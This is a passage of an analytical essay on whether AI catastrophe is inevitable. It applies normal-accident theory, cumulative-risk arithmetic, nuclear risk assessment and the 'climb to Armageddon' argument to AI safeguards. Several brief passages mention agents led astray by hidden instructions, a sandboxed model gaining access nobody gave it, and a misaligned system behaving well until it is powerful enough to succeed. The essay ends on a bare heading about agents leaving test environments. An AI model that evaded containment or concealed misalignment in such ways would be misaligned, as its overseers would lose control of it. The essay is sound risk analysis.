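- Managers take the absence of disaster so far as proof of safety.
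- Divisions within the organisation keep warnings from the people who could act on them.
- Outside overseers come to depend on the organisation they oversee.

Boeing employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf. Barkett and colleagues compare this with AI companies that write their own safety policies, run their own tests and decide for themselves whether they have passed.

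The comparison is plausible, but it is weak evidence that a disaster is coming. All three cases ended in disaster, so they can't show how often organisations with the same four problems avoid one. Perrow similarly complained that accident investigators generally blame the conditions they find at the site, and nobody checks the plants that had the same conditions but no accident. Three Mile Island also fits the comparison poorly. Barkett and colleagues describe years of improvised workarounds at the damaged reactor, but it had received its operating licence only 13 months before the accident.

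They acknowledge that they have no proof of drift at AI companies, and that the same facts could reflect companies learning as they go. They propose a useful test based on how companies revise their safety policies. Changes should follow new information about safety if companies are learning, but should loosen the rules after a competitor's release if companies are drifting.

### Which of Perrow's conditions AI meets

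Matthijs Maas was among the first to apply Perrow's theory to modern AI, in *Regulating for "Normal AI Accidents"* (2018). He argued that many AI applications would be prone to normal accidents because they are opaque and closely connected with other systems. In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), Bianchi and colleagues conclude that a normal accident is only a matter of time, because they expect different algorithms to interact directly as AI spreads, which would make the combined system tightly coupled.

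In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy extend Perrow's point about safeguards to tools that explain what an AI model is doing. A wrong explanation can delay the diagnosis of a failure, just as conflicting gauges confused the crew at Three Mile Island. They would rather a system report only that something has failed than give a misleading reason.

Hendrycks and colleagues also rely on Perrow when they call accidents in complex systems inevitable, but they recommend audits, safety cultures and other measures borrowed from high-reliability organisations. Those recommendations are consistent with the claim if "inevitable" means that the accident rate can't reach zero, but they would make little sense if it meant that a catastrophe is certain whatever anyone does.

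AI models clearly meet the condition of complexity, since even their developers have to infer what happens inside them from indirect signs. Coupling depends much more on how people use the model:

| Use of AI | Unexpected interactions | Time and slack to correct a fault |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot drafts a letter | Few | Plenty, because a person can read the letter before sending it |
| A company trains a new model | Many | Usually plenty, because staff can stop and go back to a saved copy |
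| An agent can change a live database | Many | Little, unless there is a separate backup |
| Trading programs respond to one another's orders | Many | Almost none without a forced pause |

On this rough reading, the first use is close to Perrow's post office, and training is closer to his university. The slack in training helps only if someone uses it, and nobody did on the night OpenAI's reward had the wrong sign.

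The trading example has already happened with simpler software. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped push American share prices down sharply within minutes. A safety mechanism at a Chicago exchange then paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds. This gave people and programs enough time to reconsider their orders, and prices began to recover. The accident was arguably normal in Perrow's sense, but a simple, independent safeguard kept it from becoming much worse.

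Many companies also build on the same few AI models, so a common-cause failure could hit all of them. How far such a failure would spread is hard to predict. Before the year 2000, many people feared that computers would misread the date and set off a chain of failures around the world. There were many failures, but they stayed isolated, and Perrow admitted that the world is "not as tightly coupled as many of us thought". In July 2024, a single faulty update to a security program crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights in several countries. These were fewer than 1 percent of Windows machines, but they included many that airlines, banks and hospitals depended on.

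AI companies may have less relevant experience to draw on than the organisations in the Berkeley research. A carrier's crew repeats much the same operations thousands of times with equipment it knows well, while an AI company replaces its main product every few months with one whose abilities it is still discovering. Its staff can learn from frequent small failures, such as deleted files, if they report and study them, but those lessons may not apply to a much more capable model.

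Competition can also remove slack that the technology allows. No physical process forces a company to release a model on a particular day, or to let an agent delete data without leaving time for someone to undo it. Perrow thought that a pure normal accident happens without such pressure, when nobody has done anything seriously wrong. An AI accident that resulted from a skipped test or a missing backup would be preventable, and a company could reduce that risk far more cheaply than a reactor's owners could redesign its cooling system.

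## How small risks add up over time

Perrow's theory offers a reason some errors get past all the safeguards. Premise 4 adds that such a failure is nearly certain given enough time or use. The usual argument for this premise is a short calculation.

Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of failing in every year. It gets through one year with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* years in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

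*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At 1 percent a year, the cumulative risk is about 10 percent after a decade, 63 percent after a century and 99 percent after 460 years. The same formula applies to number of uses instead of years. If an AI agent does serious damage once in a million tasks, and customers give it 10,000 tasks a day, the chance of at least one such case reaches 63 percent in 100 days.

### Risks that fall

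In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within a decade "a mathematical certainty", as The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) recounts. The essay objects to such reasoning because people react to danger, so one year's risk affects the next. Nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had brought it so close in 1962.

Suppose the risk starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth each year, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent. The yearly risks will never add up to more than 10 percent. The chance of ever having a failure is slightly lower, about 9.5 percent, because the sum double-counts cases with more than one failure. Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, made the same calculation for nuclear war with a starting risk of 1 percent that falls by a fifth each year, and put the probability for all time at 5 percent.

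The result depends heavily on how the risk changes:

| Yearly risk, starting at 1 percent | Chance of a failure within 20 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 18% | 63% | Certain |
| Falls by a tenth each year | 8% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Falls to a half of its starting value in year two, a third in year three, and so on | 4% | 5% | Certain |
| Rises by a tenth each year | 44% | Certain | Certain |

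If a yearly risk falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its starting value, failure is eventually certain in theory. But the cumulative chance of failure would not reach 50 percent for more than 10²⁹ years.

Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) showed in *The Probability of Nuclear War* that if the risk falls by a constant percentage each year, the probability of eventual failure always stays below 1. Reductions that get smaller each year may not be enough. If a risk of 1 percent a year falls by 10 percent in the first year, 9 percent in the second, 8.1 percent in the third and so on, it levels off at about 0.36 percent a year, and failure is again certain eventually.

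The formula also requires a known risk. Suppose experts can't tell whether the yearly risk is 2 percent or zero, and consider both equally likely. The average is 1 percent, but the chance of a failure within a century is 43 percent, not the 63 percent that a known yearly risk of 1 percent would give, because there is an even chance that the risk is zero.

Cappelen and colleagues' argument that safeguards will one day fall too far behind the danger has the same gap as premise 4. It works if the fluctuations stay as large, but not if they shrink quickly enough. The risk from AI could also rise for years, since developers keep making models more capable and giving them more to do. An AI catastrophe is inevitable only if the risk rises, stays level or falls too slowly. We can't tell from arithmetic alone which of these will happen.

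### Safeguards in series

Engineers keep the yearly risk low mainly through defence in depth, which uses several safeguards in series so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. In Reason's Swiss cheese model, each safeguard is a slice whose holes are its weaknesses, and harm gets through when the holes line up. The holes open, close and move as equipment ages and staff come and go.

If three safeguards each fail once in 100 times, and do so independently, all three fail together once in a million times (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) reports that General Electric reasoned this way about its reactors in 1966. The company expected each of three major subsystems to fail only once in 100 years, so it put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million per year.

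Now suppose that 5 percent of these failures have a common cause that defeats all three safeguards at once, such as a fire or a shared design flaw. The chance of this is 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times the risk in the first calculation. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would leave this figure unchanged, but cutting the shared 5 percent to 1 percent would improve it to about 1 in 10,000. Human error can also be a common cause, as when a technician who misunderstands a procedure sets three backup sensors wrongly in the same way.

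### Fukushima Daiichi

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the outside power lines to Fukushima Daiichi, the station up the coast from Daini. The running reactors shut down, and diesel generators powered the cooling pumps. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high came over the sea wall. It disabled 12 of the station's 13 diesel generators and, as the IAEA reports, flooded some of the emergency batteries. The cores of three reactors melted.

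Raju uses the generators to show the danger of assuming independence. The tsunami disabled 12 of the 13. If each had a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that exactly 12 would fail in the same year would be about 1 in 85 billion. The generator that kept working was cooled by air, so it did not need the wrecked seawater pumps, and its electrical panels had stayed dry. Staff used it to cool Units 5 and 6.

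People had decided where to put the generators and how high to build the wall, so the station's vulnerability was a latent condition. The Japan Times (2015) reported that the IAEA criticised the station's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, and Japanese regulators for failing to prevent the disaster although they knew a large tsunami could hit the station. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), which reviews a history of nuclear risk, the company had considered higher walls but rejected them because its managers feared visible upgrades would make the public think nuclear power was unsafe.

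According to the summary in SONE's *IAEA Fukushima Report*, the IAEA kept defence in depth but recommended making safeguards more independent and more varied, so that a single hazard could not defeat them all.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

A probabilistic risk assessment estimates the chance of an accident by combining the chances of the failures that lead to it. Engineers draw an event tree, which starts with a problem such as a leaking pipe and branches wherever a safeguard could work or fail. For each safeguard, they then draw a fault tree, which works backwards from its failure to the possible causes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that the probabilities of these failures come from historical data, component tests and expert judgement. The probabilities of operator errors come from human reliability analysis.

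Suppose a pipe leaks once in 1,000 years, the main emergency pump then fails one time in 100, and the backup pump fails one time in 50. If the pumps are independent, core damage happens once in 5 million years. But the fault trees may show that half of the main pump's failures come from a loss of power, and that the backup uses the same supply. Both pumps then fail together about one time in 200, and core damage happens about once in 200,000 years. The method can reveal a shared weakness only if somebody thinks to include it.

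The first large assessment was the 1975 Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), also called the Rasmussen report after Norman Rasmussen, the professor who led it. He worked for the US Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power and wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. His team estimated the chance of a core meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, writes in the agency's *The Reactor Safety Study* that a committee under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the Rasmussen team's method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". Lewis told the television programme *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report* that he had no reason to believe the team had overstated or understated the risk, but that it had greatly understated the uncertainty. The industry was more confident. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the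 Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the true risk was most likely lower than Rasmussen's figures and at most four times higher.

In January 1979 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as important sources of risk, and American regulators gradually returned to the study's method. They could use the team's list of weak points even though they couldn't rely on its estimate of the total risk.

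### Predicted and observed meltdowns

Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, compared such predictions with what had happened. Later studies of American and German reactors had predicted average rates from 1 in 250,000 to about 1 in 2,900 per reactor-year, which means one reactor operating for one year. The observed rate depends on which accidents count:

| Source | What counts | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
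|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raju | Significant melting of fuel at commercial reactors | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,906 |
| Raju, alternative count | The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,541 |
| Rose and Sweeting | Core melts at power reactors, with Fukushima as one accident | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| World Nuclear Association | "Major" accidents, meaning Chernobyl and Fukushima | 2 | Over 20,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |

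Raju counts the three Fukushima reactors separately because each contributed to the total operating experience. Rose and Sweeting count them as one because a single event caused all three meltdowns. Rose and Sweeting also leave out partial meltdowns in France and East Germany that Raju includes, but add one from 1967 in Scotland. The World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry, leaves out even Three Mile Island. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* objects to dividing accidents by reactor-years at all, because many of the meltdowns on longer lists happened early or in experimental reactors, and technology and regulation have changed a lot since.

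With so few accidents, chance also affects the estimated rate. Rose and Sweeting's 95 percent confidence interval runs from one meltdown in 1,442 reactor-years to one in 13,548, which excludes Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000. If his rate had applied worldwide, the chance of four or more meltdowns by the end of 2011 would have been about 0.7 percent. But his team studied American reactors, which had one meltdown in 3,731 reactor-years. At his rate, the chance of at least one was about 17 percent, so the American record doesn't rule out his estimate.

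Raju goes further and argues that the record discredits the whole method. Manufacturers put the risk of core damage at about 1 in 1.4 million per year for the EPR, a French design, and 1 in 2 million for the American AP1000. He calculates that, given the record, rates this low are almost impossible even if safety has steadily improved. But the record comes from older designs, and he assumed that safety had improved at most fifty-fold since the first commercial reactors. His result depends largely on that assumption, because the manufacturers' figures are roughly 700 to 1,000 times lower than the observed rate.

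*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports that specialists in probabilistic assessment reply that many assessments cover only normal operation or faults that start inside the plant. On this view, the method is sound and engineers need to apply it more widely. That is a fair defence of the method, but it does not justify presenting a partial total as the whole risk. At Fukushima Daiichi, the IAEA found weaknesses that no probabilistic assessment had fully evaluated. A figure of 1 in 2 million is hard to trust because one hazard that the analysts overlooked could easily outweigh all the ones they counted.

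### Whether the rate has fallen

Wheatley and colleagues compiled 174 nuclear accidents from 1946 to 2014. The rate of accidents costing more than $20 million began to fall in the 1970s and dropped sharply after Chernobyl. It then levelled off at an estimated 0.002 to 0.003 accidents per reactor per year.

Rose and Sweeting found that the trend in nuclear accident rates depended on which list of accidents they used. A short list from *The Guardian* showed no clear decline after the first few years. In a longer list, the rate fell from 0.01 per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.004 in 2010, or about 2 percent a year. If a 1 percent annual risk fell at that pace, the chance of it ever causing a failure would still be about 40 percent.

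Accidents can become less frequent while the worst ones become more severe. Wheatley and colleagues found that the typical cost of an accident fell by a factor of about 3.5 after Three Mile Island, but that extreme costs became more common. Fukushima accounted for nearly 60 percent of the total cost of the 174 accidents they studied. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) reports that incidents fell by about 70 percent after Chernobyl, but that the industry did not get significantly better at keeping them from escalating. A drop in minor incidents is therefore weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

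American regulators also track precursors, which are events or faults that raise the chance of core damage by at least about one in a million. The *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 74 from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. The rate showed no significant trend within that decade. Two of the 74 precursors accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk.

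These records support premise 4 for the world's reactors as a group. At Rose and Sweeting's rate, 443 reactors would have about three meltdowns in 25 years, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 7.7. The premise is much weaker for a single reactor, which would have about a 1.6 percent chance of a meltdown in 60 years.

### Attempts to assess AI in the same way

Several groups have tried to adapt probabilistic risk assessment to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which assessors list a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it has access to. They then trace paths from these to possible harms, and also work backwards from the harms. They rate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten, because there is too little data for precise figures.

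A second method focuses on misuse. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a scenario into steps and assigns a probability to each. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to cyberattacks. Analysts estimate how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely they are to succeed at each step and how much damage they do. Experts then judge how much AI changes each number, based partly on models' scores on hacking tests.

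*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these methods. One problem is that most current risk models treat their uncertain numbers as independent, although an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others too. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the chance of success at each is equally likely to be 30 or 70 percent. If the chances vary independently, the attack succeeds about 3 percent of the time. If they are either all 30 percent or all 70 percent, it succeeds about 8.5 percent of the time on average. Analysts who wrongly assume independence would understate this risk by almost a factor of three.

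Most of the models also describe a fixed attack on a fixed defence, while real attackers and defenders adapt. Analysts can cover only some of the possible scenarios, so the results may be lower bounds on the risk. Some groups have used language models in place of scarce human experts to estimate the risks of AI.

The most serious objection is that AI has no stable design or accident record from which to estimate its risks. An engineer can split a power grid into generators, lines and breakers with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can split a neural network this way and that developers keep changing it. They compare assessing AI to assessing a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation". Reactors also differ from one another and change after accidents, and some nuclear experts conclude that their risk is unknowable. Wheatley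 and colleagues reply that insurers find usable patterns among customers who also learn from their accidents. But insurers have many past claims to work from, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

The short record without an AI catastrophe is almost no help in estimating the yearly risk. The four years since ChatGPT's release are compatible with a yearly risk as high as 53 percent (at the 95 percent confidence level). Developers can count how often an agent misbehaves per test run, but that rate may not apply to the next model or a different task.

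Jackson and colleagues suggest building several rough models and checking whether they agree on which safeguards would help most, even if their estimates of total risk differ. Developers could use such a ranking much as regulators used Rasmussen's list of weak points. Premise 4, however, depends on the total risk. If assessors can only place the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, then the chance within a century could range from about 10 percent to near certainty, even if the yearly risk never changes.

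## What changes when a system is given more power

An estimate of how often a system fails doesn't measure how much harm each failure does. Premise 5 is that a single failure is a catastrophe if the AI system has enough power. "Power" can mean three things here, and engineers limit each differently.

### Capability, authority and potential harm

A system's power can mean its capability (what it can do), its authority (what it is allowed to do), or its potential harm (the most damage a single failure could cause). Potential harm depends partly on the system's surroundings, such as how many people live downwind of a chemical plant.

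Each of these can change while the others stay the same. Rescorla (2026) explains in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that a developer can make an agent more powerful without changing the model, by giving it more tools. An agent that can only look up when colleagues are free and send them invitations can at worst fill their calendars with bogus meetings. If the same model has a tool that runs any command on the user's computer, it can delete the user's files.

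Potential harm can differ even when capability and authority are equal. An agent with full control over a practice copy of a hospital's records can do little damage, but with the same control over the real records it could endanger patients. Similarly, the Davis-Besse reactor survived much the same sequence of events as Three Mile Island partly because it was running at low power, so there was far less heat to remove from its core.

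A highly capable model in a well-sealed sandbox has little authority, but if it is good at finding vulnerabilities, it might gain access that nobody gave it. Capability can also be dangerous because of the goal it serves. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI system pursuing a fixed goal defined by outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, while simple or even random behaviour would be safe. Limiting capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable, but that amount is difficult for a developer to find.

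### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. The update was a small file of patterns to help the company's Falcon program recognise a type of attack. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the new patterns used 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the twenty-first, it tried to access memory that it should not have touched.

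In an ordinary program, this error would normally have crashed only that program. But part of Falcon ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it could monitor the whole machine and malicious software could not easily switch it off. An invalid read in the kernel crashes the entire computer. Falcon also loaded during startup, so many computers crashed again whenever they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

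The file had almost no capability. The damage came from Falcon's authority over each computer and from the number of computers that received the file at once. CrowdStrike could have limited the damage by sending the file to a few customers first, as it already did with new versions of the program. It later adopted this practice for such files. Removing Falcon from the kernel would have been a more thorough remedy, but its deep access was part of what made the program useful. The outage fell far short of a catastrophe, partly because technicians could undo it.

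### Reactors that slow down when they overheat

A reactor's potential harm comes from the radioactive material in its core, which designers can't remove. They can choose materials that weaken the reaction as it heats up, provide cooling that works without pumps or operators, and put a containment building around the reactor. In the RBMK reactor at Chernobyl, steam strengthened the reaction instead of weakening it.

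On 3 April 1986, engineers tested how far such measures could go at Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), a small reactor in Idaho that produced about 20 megawatts of electricity. Its core sat in a large pool of liquid sodium, and its fuel was a metal alloy. Argonne National Laboratory's *Passively safe reactors rely on nature to keep them cool* (2002) explains that when such a core gets too hot, the fuel, sodium and steel expand, so neutrons hit fewer uranium nuclei and more of them escape. This slows the reaction without anyone doing anything. The sodium circulates naturally as it warms, carrying away the decay heat, and its boiling point is 300 to 400°C above the core's operating temperature.

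For the first test, the team ran the reactor at full power, disabled the automatic shutdown for a loss of coolant flow, and cut the power to the pumps. For the second, they stopped the flow that carried heat out of the pool. Both times the temperature rose briefly, the reaction died down by itself, and the temperature settled near its normal level within ten minutes. In the second test, the sodium entering the core warmed by only about 45°C, according to *Predicted and measured response of the EBR-II plant*. Neither test damaged the reactor. Till (1987), in *The Integral Fast Reactor*, contrasts these results with the explosion at Chernobyl 23 days later.

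The tests covered only one kind of accident, a loss of cooling. Planchon, Golden and colleagues (1987), in *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests*, calculated that a control rod moving out of the core during the loss-of-flow test could easily have overpowered the natural slowdown, so they switched off the motors that moved the rods. The pumps also had to slow down gradually, over about 95 seconds in one version of the test. If the pumps had stopped much faster at high power, the reactor would have needed an emergency shutdown, and the team kept one ready with its own temperature trigger.

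EBR-II still depended on people, but mostly on designers and analysts who could check their work in advance. The team ran 19 loss-of-flow tests, starting at about a sixth of full power, and compared the results with its predictions after each one. Forgetting to restart a pump would have been much less likely to cause a meltdown there than in a reactor that needs pumped cooling.

### Least privilege and separation

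Security engineers usually can't rely on a law of physics, so they restrict access. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which each user or program gets only the access its task requires. They valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. They also recommended that important actions require two keys, as a bank's safe-deposit box does, so that no single accident or deception is enough to defeat the protection.

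Engineers also separate systems so that a fault or an intruder in one can't reach another. A hospital might keep its scanners off the network that its staff use for email. A shared password weakens this separation, because an intruder who steals it from one system can use it to enter the other. Shared credentials played a part in an incident at OpenAI in 2026.

These methods have rough counterparts for AI agents, and each makes the agent less useful.

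| Limit in the older fields | Counterpart for an AI agent | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A reaction that slows as it heats up | A separate program cuts the agent's speed or budget when errors pile up | The agent also slows down on difficult but legitimate work |
| Cooling that needs no operator | Permissions expire unless someone renews them, and deletions take effect only after a day | Long tasks stall overnight, and deleted data takes up space for longer |
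| Containment | The agent works in a sandbox with no internet connection | It can't look anything up or install new software |
| Least privilege | The agent can read a database but not change it | It can find a fault, but a person has to fix it |
| Separation | The agent that reads incoming email can't make payments | A person or a second system has to pay the invoices |

Limits like these matter because nobody knows how to secure an agent completely. According to Rescorla, an agent's behaviour becomes untrustworthy once it reads material from a third party, which may contain hidden instructions. But an agent that reads nothing from outsiders is useless for most office work. The best current practice is to assume the model will misbehave and restrict the damage it can do.

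The counterpart to EBR-II's expanding metal is also much weaker than the original. Steel expands regardless of what anyone wants, but a program that restrains an agent works only as long as nobody switches it off and the agent doesn't find a way around it. Users have a reason to switch it off if it slows them down. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls the burden of making an AI system safe a "safety tax" and notes that a higher tax gives developers more incentive to proceed unsafely. Delaying deletions looks like the best trade-off in the table, because it places little burden on users and makes a common kind of error reversible. Cutting off internet access protects against much more, but few customers would accept it for everyday work.

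### The climb to Armageddon

Many safety measures make failures rarer but not less severe. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen et al., *Philosophical Studies*, 2025) argues that such measures may do more harm than good.

They begin with a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will help her get higher but won't keep her from falling. Giving her the chalk turns a few broken bones into a probable death. The argument about AI has the same structure:

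1. An AI safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people should not provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments or locking the front door, because neither leads to more dangerous instruments or burglars. Cappelen and colleagues leave open whether it applies to nuclear safety, since premises 2 and 3 seem not to apply unless one accident sets off others. A reactor that has run safely for forty years is no more powerful than when it opened. This limits what we can learn from the reactor record about AI, whose developers tend to respond to success by building more powerful systems.

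That tendency is the main support for premise 3. *AI Survival Stories*, a later paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, argues that researchers will keep making AI systems more powerful as long as the systems remain safe. Safety research can also speed this up directly, since a more obedient model is a better product. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) therefore recommended that safety researchers also report how their work affects general capabilities, to show that it lowers the total risk. But premise 3 does not fit every safety measure. In an online discussion of the paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, one reader objected that the main measure some advocates want is a halt, which would keep the climber from going any higher.

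Premise 1 rests largely on bottlenecking, the limit that fallible people and devices put on any safeguard's reliability. An overseer may miss what an AI system is doing, and a shutdown switch may jam. But several safeguards together can be far more reliable than any one of them if they are largely independent. The case for demanding near-perfect reliability depends on the view that AI's potential harm may have no upper limit. If there is a limit, ordinary reliability may be enough.

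### A model of the first failure

A simple model makes the argument precise. Suppose a failure in the first year would do 1 unit of damage, and that this grows by 20 percent a year as AI becomes more powerful. If there has been no failure so far, the chance of one in the coming year is *p*. The first failure then comes in year *n* with probability *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ and does 1.2ⁿ⁻¹ units of damage. Adding up all the years gives the expected damage:

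*D* = *p* / (1 − 1.2(1 − *p*))

With a 50 percent yearly chance of failure, the expected size of the first failure, *D*, is 0.5/0.4, or 1.25 units. If a safeguard halves that chance to 25 percent, *D* doubles to 0.25/0.1, or 2.5 units.

If the yearly chance of failure is 20 percent, the expected damage is 5 units. If the chance is one in six or lower, the expected damage is infinite, because very late failures are rare but enormous. Most outcomes are far milder. Even with the safeguard, there is a 58 percent chance that the first failure comes within three years and does at most 1.44 units of damage.

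Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies, which they call mitigation, holism and optimism. Each amounts to changing an assumption in this model.

### If power is capped

Mitigation means reducing the harm from a failure, on the assumption that one will happen. Suppose limits on what AI systems can reach cap the damage at 2 units. The expected size of the first failure is then about 1.21 units without the safeguard and 1.49 with it. The safeguard still makes the first failure worse, but by less than a quarter, and delays it from year two to year four on average. If the cap is 1 unit, the safeguard delays the failure without making it worse.

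The same is true if a failure today could already kill everyone. A footnote in the paper limits the argument to failures below the maximum level of damage, just as extra height makes a fall worse only until the fall is fatal. The paper describes such a maximum as doubtful for AI. Its definition of failure also matters, because a cap that kept every system below the threshold of 10,000 deaths would make premise 1 false.

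One objection to relying on mitigation is that it depends on the same fallible people as prevention, and that undoing harm is harder than causing it, just as calming ripples in a pond takes far more precision than making them. Mitigation can also spread out the possible dates of failure, which raises the expected damage if power keeps growing. In the model, a failure certain to come in year five does 2.07 units of damage. An even chance of failure in year one or year nine has the same average date but an expected damage of 2.65 units. If damage is capped at 2 units, however, the spread lowers the expected damage from 2 units to 1.5.

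These replies are strongest against cleaning up after a disaster. The paper accepts that fixing handles to the rock face could be a great idea, because handles make a fall less likely and also give the climber something to grab on the way down. Least privilege works similarly, since an agent without access to a power grid is less likely to cause a blackout and less able to make one worse. But the limits on access have to hold as models improve, and customers will keep asking for agents that can do more.

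### If small failures teach

The model counts only the first failure. That makes sense if the first failure is also the last, but developers may repair the damage and carry on. What matters then is the total damage, which depends on how much they learn. Here is the expected total over ten years, with no cap:

| What happens after a failure | Yearly chance starts at 50 percent | Yearly chance starts at 25 percent |
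|---|---|---|
| Developers carry on and learn nothing | 13.0 units | 6.5 units |
| Each failure halves the yearly chance from then on | 4.9 units | 3.6 units |
| There is never another failure | 1.2 units | 1.6 units |

The safeguard reduces total damage unless the first failure prevents all later ones. Learning from small failures is very valuable, but in the middle case it only narrows the safeguard's advantage.

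The authors group replies of this kind under holism, which means judging a safety measure by its overall consequences. They accept the principle in one example, in which a terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city. If nobody can stop the later attacks, saving the village is obviously right, even though it makes the first attack bigger. But they argue that an AI Armageddon is not certain in the way those attacks are. Another kind of holism is the view that AI's benefits, such as cures for diseases, would outweigh the risk. The authors find this calculation too speculative, because a very powerful AI could create a terrible virus as well as cure one.

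One reply to the hope that people will learn from accidents is that if the argument holds for one increase in a system's power, it holds for every increase. That would follow if every increase started from zero. But after a small AI accident, developers still have their models and computers, so the next failure starts from at least the same level of power.

The argument is therefore much stronger if an early accident makes people stop developing AI. *AI Survival Stories* imagines a safety technology that prevents an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed, development continues, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. The paper suggests "accident leveraging", which means pointing to accidents that have happened to win support for a ban on dangerous research.

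Replying in *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never happen or may prove unnecessary. They also doubt that this would work, because companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch, and after a very large one it might be too late. A misaligned system might also behave well until it was powerful enough to succeed, so there might be no warning. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answered in December 2025 that they don't support causing accidents or allowing them to happen, only making good use of those that occur.

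That answer addresses the ethical objection but not the practical one. Three Mile Island, one of the examples in *AI Survival Stories*, discouraged American companies from ordering new reactors for decades. The Soviet Union kept building them, and one at Chernobyl exploded seven years after Three Mile Island. An early AI accident would prevent a later one only if every developer capable of causing the later one learned from the first.

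### If failure may never come

Optimists reject premise 1 and expect safeguards to keep ahead of the danger. The authors reply that merely making disasters rarer postpones the first one and so makes it worse. Safety would have to improve faster than danger grows. They doubt that it can, because safety requires a precision that causing damage does not. They compare this to darts, where hitting a bullseye that covers a tenth of the board can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board.

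The model supports their standard, though not their pessimism. If the yearly chance of failure falls, as the risks in some industries have, failure may never come. But if power grows by 20 percent a year without a cap, the expected damage is finite only if the yearly chance of failure falls by more than a sixth each year. If that chance starts at 25 percent and falls by a tenth each year, there is about a 7 percent chance that failure never comes, but the expected damage is still infinite. If it halves each year instead, there is a 58 percent chance that failure never comes, and the expected damage is 0.5 units, less than half of the 1.25 units without the safeguard.

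So the value of a delay depends on what developers do with it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power among customers, research to make AI stronger and research to make it safer. If the company slows down without doing more safety research, existing models could cause harm for more months, and moving to a stronger model remains just as dangerous. But safety research produces knowledge that also protects later models. In one scenario, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then develops its models at the original pace while using the spare computing power for more safety research. It reaches the same level of AI within a year of the original date, with an 8 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

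Gan's figures, including the 75 percent, rest on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. They also depend on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In the scenario, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without protection, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes about three months of the company's entire computing power if the research is as productive as Gan estimates from the group's judgements. If it is less than 57 percent as productive, no policy can keep the monthly danger below the limit and also finish within a year of the original date.

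## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

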